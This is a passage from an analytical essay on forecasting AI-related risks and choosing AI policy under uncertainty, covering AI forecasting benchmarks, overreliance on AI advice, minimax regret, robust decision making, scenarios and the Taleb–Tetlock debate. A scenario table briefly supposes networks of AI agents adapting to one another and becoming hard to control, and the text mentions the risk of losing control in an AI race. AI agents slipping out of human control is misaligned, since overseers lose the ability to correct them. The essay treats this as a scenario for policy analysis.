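Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months. Nobody has tested an AI system's forecasts over 10 or 25 years, and there is no good way to do this quickly. Researchers can ask a current model to forecast 2015 from the standpoint of 1990, but its training data includes what happened. Telling the model to ignore this doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to disregard outcomes in their training data. A model trained only on text from before 1990 would avoid this problem, but it would have far less training data than today's systems.

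The accuracy of AI forecasters also depends on the type of question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models and found that news articles made their forecasts better in some fields and worse in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or shifted the meaning of a term in the question. The last mistake would be especially damaging for terms such as "loss of human influence", which are already vague.

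In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what conditional questions mean. Researchers told Alexander in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They were preparing a better test, separate from the experiments with the game Freeciv. Until that test produces results, a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence that a system can estimate how a treaty would change the risk of war.

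AI forecasters have also repeated the human mistake of expecting too little from AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that OpenAI published a solution in September. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and some experts doubt that forecasts about AI are especially flawed. But it would make sense for AI forecasters to share the human bias, because they learn from the same history and developers teach them the same habits. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which misled many human forecasters of AI.

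Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Five months later, the best systems had matched that standard.

A test closer to structural risk is already under way. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), human forecasters on Metaculus expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while the AI systems of two companies, Mantic and FutureSearch, both expected 56. A rating of 56 would be in line with the trend since September 2025, and 51 would be a record low. The result will show only who better predicted the experts' opinions over five months, but many such tests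 across dozens of countries would begin to show whether AI can forecast slow political change.

### What cheap forecasts make possible

Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, an analyst could forecast 1,000 linked questions for $1,400, and updating them all daily for a year would cost about $511,000. CSET hoped to monitor dozens of quantities continually with Foretell's crowd, and a medium-sized government department could now afford to monitor far more.

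Cheap forecasts also let analysts see how an answer depends on its assumptions. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood. An official could ask for the chance of a race between the United States and China under 50 combinations of export rules, technical progress and election results, and repeat the exercise after each major event. AI systems can also use sources that most analysts would skip. For one Metaculus question, a company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

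When a system makes many linked forecasts, analysts can check them for contradictions without waiting for the outcome. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that an AI treaty will exist by 2035, a 5% chance of war if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of war must then be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. If the system separately gives 8%, at least one of its figures is wrong. But consistent figures can still all be too high. If the system instead gave a 10% chance of war with a treaty, 40% without one and 28% overall, its figures would pass the same check.

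Asking more questions also does not provide the missing evidence about distant harms. A thousand forecasts for 2045 will remain unresolved until then, and most will depend on the same few assumptions about AI.

### Can reliance on AI forecasts become a structural risk?

Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that relying on AI for judgements about an uncertain future is itself a structural risk. The argument has three premises:

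1. People reason poorly about uncertain futures, especially when a problem is large and complicated.
2. Governments and companies therefore want help, and have strong incentives to get it from language models.
3. There is little evidence that the models are good at this, and they face basic limits. The number of possible combinations of actions, causes and evidence grows explosively, and deep uncertainty remains however much computing power a model has.

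Pilditch then describes how errors could compound. When a problem is hard to understand, officials can't easily tell that the advice was bad, so they trust it more than they should and check it less. Their skills weaken with disuse, and the models' explanations become more convincing. Other organisations take the growing use of AI as a sign that it works, and adopt it too. The risk counts as structural because each decision to use the tool may be sensible on its own, and one ministry's refusal would not stop the process.

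Widespread use of AI forecasters would also make mistakes more likely to coincide. Suppose ten governments each have a 10% chance of badly misjudging a rival's intentions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five misjudge is about 0.16%. If all ten rely on the same model and copy its errors, that chance rises to 10%, even though each government is no more likely to be wrong.

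Harford adds that people lose something when they hand over forecasting, even if the answers are good. Planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

The third premise has weakened since Pilditch wrote. There was then no positive evidence that AI reasoned better than people under uncertainty, but the best systems now match professionals on short-range questions. Pilditch also concedes that AI could be useful without overcoming the basic limits, as long as it did better than people would have done and users knew how good it was at each kind of problem. The forces that spread bad advice could then spread good advice just as quickly. People can also use AI without giving up their own judgement. In an experiment with 991 people,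 cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant built on the now-outdated GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

These replies are convincing for questions that resolve within a few months, because a ministry that relied on a bad system would soon find out. But with a forecast about 2045, nobody would notice an error in time, and the system's good short-range record could make officials trust it more than the evidence justifies. Writing down their own forecasts before seeing the system's would help officials stay in practice and show them where the two disagree.

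## What can be decided without accurate probabilities?

A government can sometimes make a sound choice about AI without knowing how likely each future is. It needs to know which policies do badly in which futures, and whether any believable set of probabilities would change the choice.

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait. It can sign a flexible agreement with its rival, with light requirements that become stricter if AI progress speeds up. Or it can impose strict limits on AI development now.

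| Policy | Slow progress | Rapid progress with cooperation | Rapid progress with rivalry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 | −20 | 20 |
| Flexible agreement | 7 | 7 | −4 | 4 |
| Strict limits | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result that any listed policy would have achieved in the same future. If progress is slow, strict limits give 0 and waiting gives 10, so strict limits have a regret of 10. The flexible agreement isn't the best policy in any of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds 4. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A government that follows this rule will sign the agreement without using any probabilities.

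Averaging the payoffs by probability usually leads to the same choice. Suppose that rapid progress with cooperation has a 20% chance, rapid progress with rivalry has a chance of *r*, and slow progress accounts for the rest. The expected values are:

- 8.4 − 30*r* for waiting;
- 7 − 11*r* for the flexible agreement;
- 1.6 for strict limits.

The agreement is the best option whenever the chance of rivalry is between about 7% and 49%, so an analyst who can only place that chance between 10% and 45% still knows enough to choose it. The 20% estimate for the chance of cooperation can also be rough. As long as that chance is no more than 40%, the agreement is best for any chance of rivalry between 16% and 34%.

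### Robust decision making

Real policies face far more than three futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method for such cases called robust decision making. They call a policy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, by the standards of people with different values. The method works like this:

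1. Analysts list the policies, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
2. A computer model runs the policies through many futures and calculates their regret.
3. The analysts pick a policy that looks robust and have the computer search for futures in which it fails.
4. They revise the policy, or add new ones, and search again.
5. For the failures that remain, they calculate how likely these would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

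Lempert and his co-authors tried this on the question of how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the 21st century. Their first 16 policies were fixed, and each sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount, from zero to four percentage points, in rich and poor countries. All 16 failed badly in some scenarios. Mild policies did too little when economies grew faster than they became cleaner, and aggressive ones wasted money when pollution would have fallen enough without them.

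Next they tried a policy that did whatever it took to meet an emissions target. The computer found a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. In that future, the policy wrecked those countries' economies. So they added a safety valve, which relaxed the target if meeting it cost more than 1% of GDP.

The safety valve still failed in 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely those futures would have to be before the best alternative became preferable, rather than asking experts how likely they were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which gives the 51 a combined probability of a little under 19% (10 × 51 ÷ (2,227 + 10 × 51) = 0.186). People might never agree whether the true probability is 3% or 12%, but they would choose the same policy either way.

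This was a demonstration with a very simple model, and its designers did not offer it as policy advice. AI is harder because nobody has a trusted model of how governments will respond to it. Analysts would need several rival models, including one that treats the AI race as a trust dilemma and another that treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. They would then look for a policy that does tolerably well in each.

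### Adaptive plans and triggers

The safety valve beat the fixed policies because it changed with circumstances. Assumption-Based Planning, an earlier RAND method that influenced Lempert and his co-authors, divides an adaptive plan into three parts. Shaping actions are meant to bring about a better future, hedging actions limit the damage if a worse one arrives, and signposts are observations that indicate a need to change course. A preset trigger goes further than a signpost by specifying in advance which action will follow which observation.

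For an AI treaty, talking with the rival would be a shaping action and training inspectors would be a hedge. The trigger for limits on training new models might be a finding that AI has doubled the speed of research at a leading company. Estimates of that speedup can be as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic, so the treaty would also have to specify who makes them and what happens when the range of plausible values includes the threshold.

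Flexibility is attractive because a government can err towards too little AI adoption or too much. *AI National Security Scenarios* warns that adopting AI too slowly could lead to national decline, and that if institutions adopt too much of it, people could lose their place in decisions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and scale up their response, and adjusting rules quickly as conditions change. Some participants in the discussion behind the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from experts' timelines, which varied widely but had shortened.

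Acting early matters because a response takes time. If limits take 18 months to put into effect and a dangerous capability doubles every four months, the capability will grow about 23-fold in that time. The trigger for the limits would therefore have to go off when the capability was at less than a twentieth of the level governments wanted to prevent. A trigger that early will cause more false alarms, and governments may be tempted to ignore it.

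Lempert and his co-authors also warn that leaders can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, and that inflexibility sometimes wins concessions. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so it helps to look unable to swerve. A safety valve that lets either side drop its limits once they become burdensome will similarly make an AI treaty weakest when the rewards for racing are greatest.

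### Scenario planning

Scenario planners describe a few contrasting futures in detail and ask how a plan would fare in each. Kilian and colleagues, whose AI study produced 15 million possible combinations, also reduced their long list of uncertainties to four scenarios. They collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings from AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums. The ratings covered 47 conditions, such as "arms race" or "fast takeoff", a leap to superintelligence within days or less. An algorithm then grouped the 1,120 usable pairs of conditions by similarity of score, and each of the four groups became a scenario.

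| Scenario | When advanced AI arrives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and cyberattacks are the main danger |
| Accelerating Change | About 2042–2062 | Power shifts from states to technology companies, and institutions can't keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | About 2042–2062 | Networks of AI agents adapt to one another and become hard to control |
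| Emergence | Before 2042 | During an arms race, a non-Western state's AI suddenly becomes far more capable |

Accelerating Change is the most clearly structural of the four. Respondents rated Emergence the least likely and the most harmful. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave an arms race 86 for impact and 67 for likelihood, and international cooperation 13 and 37.

The likelihood ratings are not probabilities. Respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66 to 20–40 years and 43 to more than 40 years, which adds up to 151 rather than 100. The method also doesn't show how likely two conditions are to occur together, because it averages their ratings. Human-level AI got 51 and a competitive takeoff got 55, so the pair scored 53. If these were independent probabilities, the chance of both would be 28%. Kilian and his co-authors say they wanted to map plausible futures, not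 predict one. A government could reasonably use their scenarios to look for weaknesses in a policy, but not to decide how much each weakness matters.

A few scenarios may not be enough even to find a policy's weaknesses. Lempert and his co-authors used their model to recreate three scenarios from the Global Scenarios Group, a team that studies sustainability. One of the mild policies did well in all three but failed badly in futures only slightly different from them. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* therefore proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios by computer.

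Writing a single detailed scenario can still reveal gaps in a policy that modelling would not. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better, and argues that many proposals fail this test. For example, anyone describing a pause in AI development soon has to decide who inspects the data centres. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a policy would work, because the writer chooses what happens in the scenario.

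Readers may also mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true in full, as with Kokotajlo's essay about 2026. A government that prepares for one crisis, such as a clash over Taiwan in an American election year, may be poorly prepared for the other forms rivalry could take.

### Hidden probabilities

None of these methods avoids probabilities entirely. Lempert and his co-authors discarded more than half of an initial 5,000 model runs because the population figures were implausible, which was sensible but required judging what is likely. Three of the four AI scenarios from 2022 put advanced AI after 2042, so a planner who gave all four equal attention would spend most of their time on dates that many forecasters now consider late.

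Payoffs can also depend on probabilities. In the invented example, the flexible agreement gives −4 under rivalry. If it gives 0 when the rival honours it and −20 when the rival breaks it, then −4 is the expected payoff at a 20% chance of cheating. At a 60% chance, the payoff falls to −12, the largest regret rises to 12, and the minimax rule selects strict limits instead. The agreement then has the best expected value only if the probability of rivalry is 13–28%, rather than 7–49%.

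Which futures are included can matter even more. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future, a war over AI, in which waiting gives −200, the agreement −100 and strict limits −10. The agreement's largest regret jumps to 90, while that of strict limits stays at 10. The minimax rule now selects strict limits, whether the chance of war is one in ten or one in a million. If the other three futures share the remaining probability in the ratio 50:20:30, strict limits have a higher expected value than the agreement only when the chance of war exceeds about 2.3%. Anyone who switches because of the war is acting as if its chance were at least that high.

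The policy that minimax regret recommends can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. For example, a crash programme to build superintelligence first might have payoffs of −30, −20 and 8. Its largest regret is 40, the highest of any option. But adding it raises the best possible payoff under rivalry from 0 to 8, which raises the agreement's largest regret from 4 to 12. The largest regret for strict limits is still 10, so the rule now recommends strict limits, although neither policy has changed. An official who preferred strict limits could get that result by proposing a reckless alternative.

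Lempert and his co-authors acknowledge other faults in the rule, including its sensitivity to improbable disasters and how easily participants can manipulate it. They use regret mainly to find where policies fail, and leave the final choice to people who have seen those failures. This use is safer if analysts also report how the result changes when they alter the futures, payoffs and options.

### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

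If the worst outcomes matter most, a government might do better to prepare for them than to seek better probabilities. Nassim Taleb, a risk analyst and former derivatives trader, has long argued for preparation. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, thinks a government needs both.

Taleb is mainly concerned with fat-tailed quantities, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Taleb (2020) argues that it makes no sense to forecast a single number for a quantity like this, such as the death toll of a pandemic. The Dutch build their flood defences for the highest seas, not for the average sea level. Where survival is at stake, Taleb wants "evidence of no harm" before people take a risk, and thinks greater uncertainty strengthens the case for caution.

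Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a harm is larger than *x*. The expected harm from events above a threshold *K* is then

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

A forecaster who estimates *P*(*K*) well has the first term right, but the second can be much larger. For a common family of fat-tailed distributions, the average size of the events above *K* is *K* × *α* ÷ (*α* − 1), where a lower *α* means a fatter tail. Suppose two analysts agree that a war over AI has a 5% chance of killing more than a million people, but disagree about *α*. Their forecasts would get the same Brier score. If *α* is 3, a war that passed that threshold would kill 1.5 million people on average. If *α* is 1.1, it would kill 11 million. If *α* is 1 or less, as Taleb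 and his co-authors believe it is for wars and pandemics, the formula gives no finite average. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the real average is finite, but it depends heavily on the very worst cases.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer an earlier version of this criticism by saying that superforecasting was never meant to measure extreme risks. The tournaments used questions that would resolve soon and had roughly a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. They admit that the benefits of their methods probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But they point out that society doesn't have the resources to prepare for every imaginable disaster, and that without some estimate of probability, a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb accepts that some warnings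 are frivolous, but to identify them somebody has to judge how likely the predicted disasters are.

Tetlock and his co-authors propose that forecasters try to distinguish real threats from false ones, while politicians decide how many false alarms to accept. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures based on their earlier research. In these figures, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

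| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Both sides can find support in these numbers. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed disaster as a loss of 50. If the disaster has a 10% chance, the best of the three settings for superforecasters is to catch 99% of threats, with an average loss of 0.86. Always taking precautions, without forecasts, gives 0.90. The forecasts reduce the loss only slightly, much as Taleb would expect. If the disaster has a 1% chance, the best setting is to catch only half of the threats, which gives an average loss of 0.41, compared with 0.99 for constant precautions and 0.50 for none. So the right amount of caution depends on whether the chance is 1% or 10%. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what an American president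 would have done differently in late 2019 after learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

Taleb and his co-authors still deny that the two approaches complement each other, because someone can be good at estimating the chance of an event without knowing how large it would be. They also ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. They are right that a good tournament record doesn't show who understands extreme harms. But Tetlock's main point can still be right, because a government with a limited budget has to compare threats, and it can't do that by size alone.

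Precaution is also hard to apply to an AI race. Racing risks a loss of control, while holding back alone might let a rival dominate, and nobody can supply evidence that either is harmless. Measures that help in both cases, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure, are easier to justify. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy, and accepting that argument does not require choosing between Taleb and Tetlock.

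### When better forecasts are worth their cost

A forecast has practical value only if it might change what somebody does. In the example with three futures, suppose slow progress has a 50% chance, rapid progress with cooperation 20% and rapid progress with rivalry 30%. The flexible agreement is then worth 3.7 on average. A government that knew the future would choose the best policy each time and average 6.6. Even a perfect forecast is therefore worth at most 2.9, which is also the agreement's average regret.

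Real forecasts are worth less. If the chance of cooperation stays at 20%, a study that will put the chance of rivalry at either 20% or 40% is worth nothing, because the government will sign the agreement either way. A study that is equally likely to put it at 5% or 55% is worth 0.55 on average, because the government would wait if the estimate were 5% and impose strict limits if it were 55%.

Refining a probability estimate slightly seldom helps much, even near a threshold. Revising the chance of rivalry from 6% to 8% changes the best policy from waiting to the agreement, but at 8% the agreement is better by only 0.12 units of payoff. The refinement can still be worth making if one unit represents an enormous loss.

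Delaying a decision to get a forecast can also do more harm than the forecast does good. Suppose the rival's offer of an agreement will expire before the study that will put the probability at 20% or 40% is finished. A government that delayed its decision until then would have to choose between waiting and strict limits, and would average 2.0 instead of 3.7.

Correcting overconfidence may be a better use of money than refining a reasonable estimate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and treats overconfidence as a problem to combat. In the example, officials who are sure that rivalry has only a 2% chance will choose to wait. If the true chance is 30%, waiting leaves them 4.3 worse off than signing the agreement. Learning that the chance could be anywhere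 from 10% to 45% would be enough to prevent the mistake.
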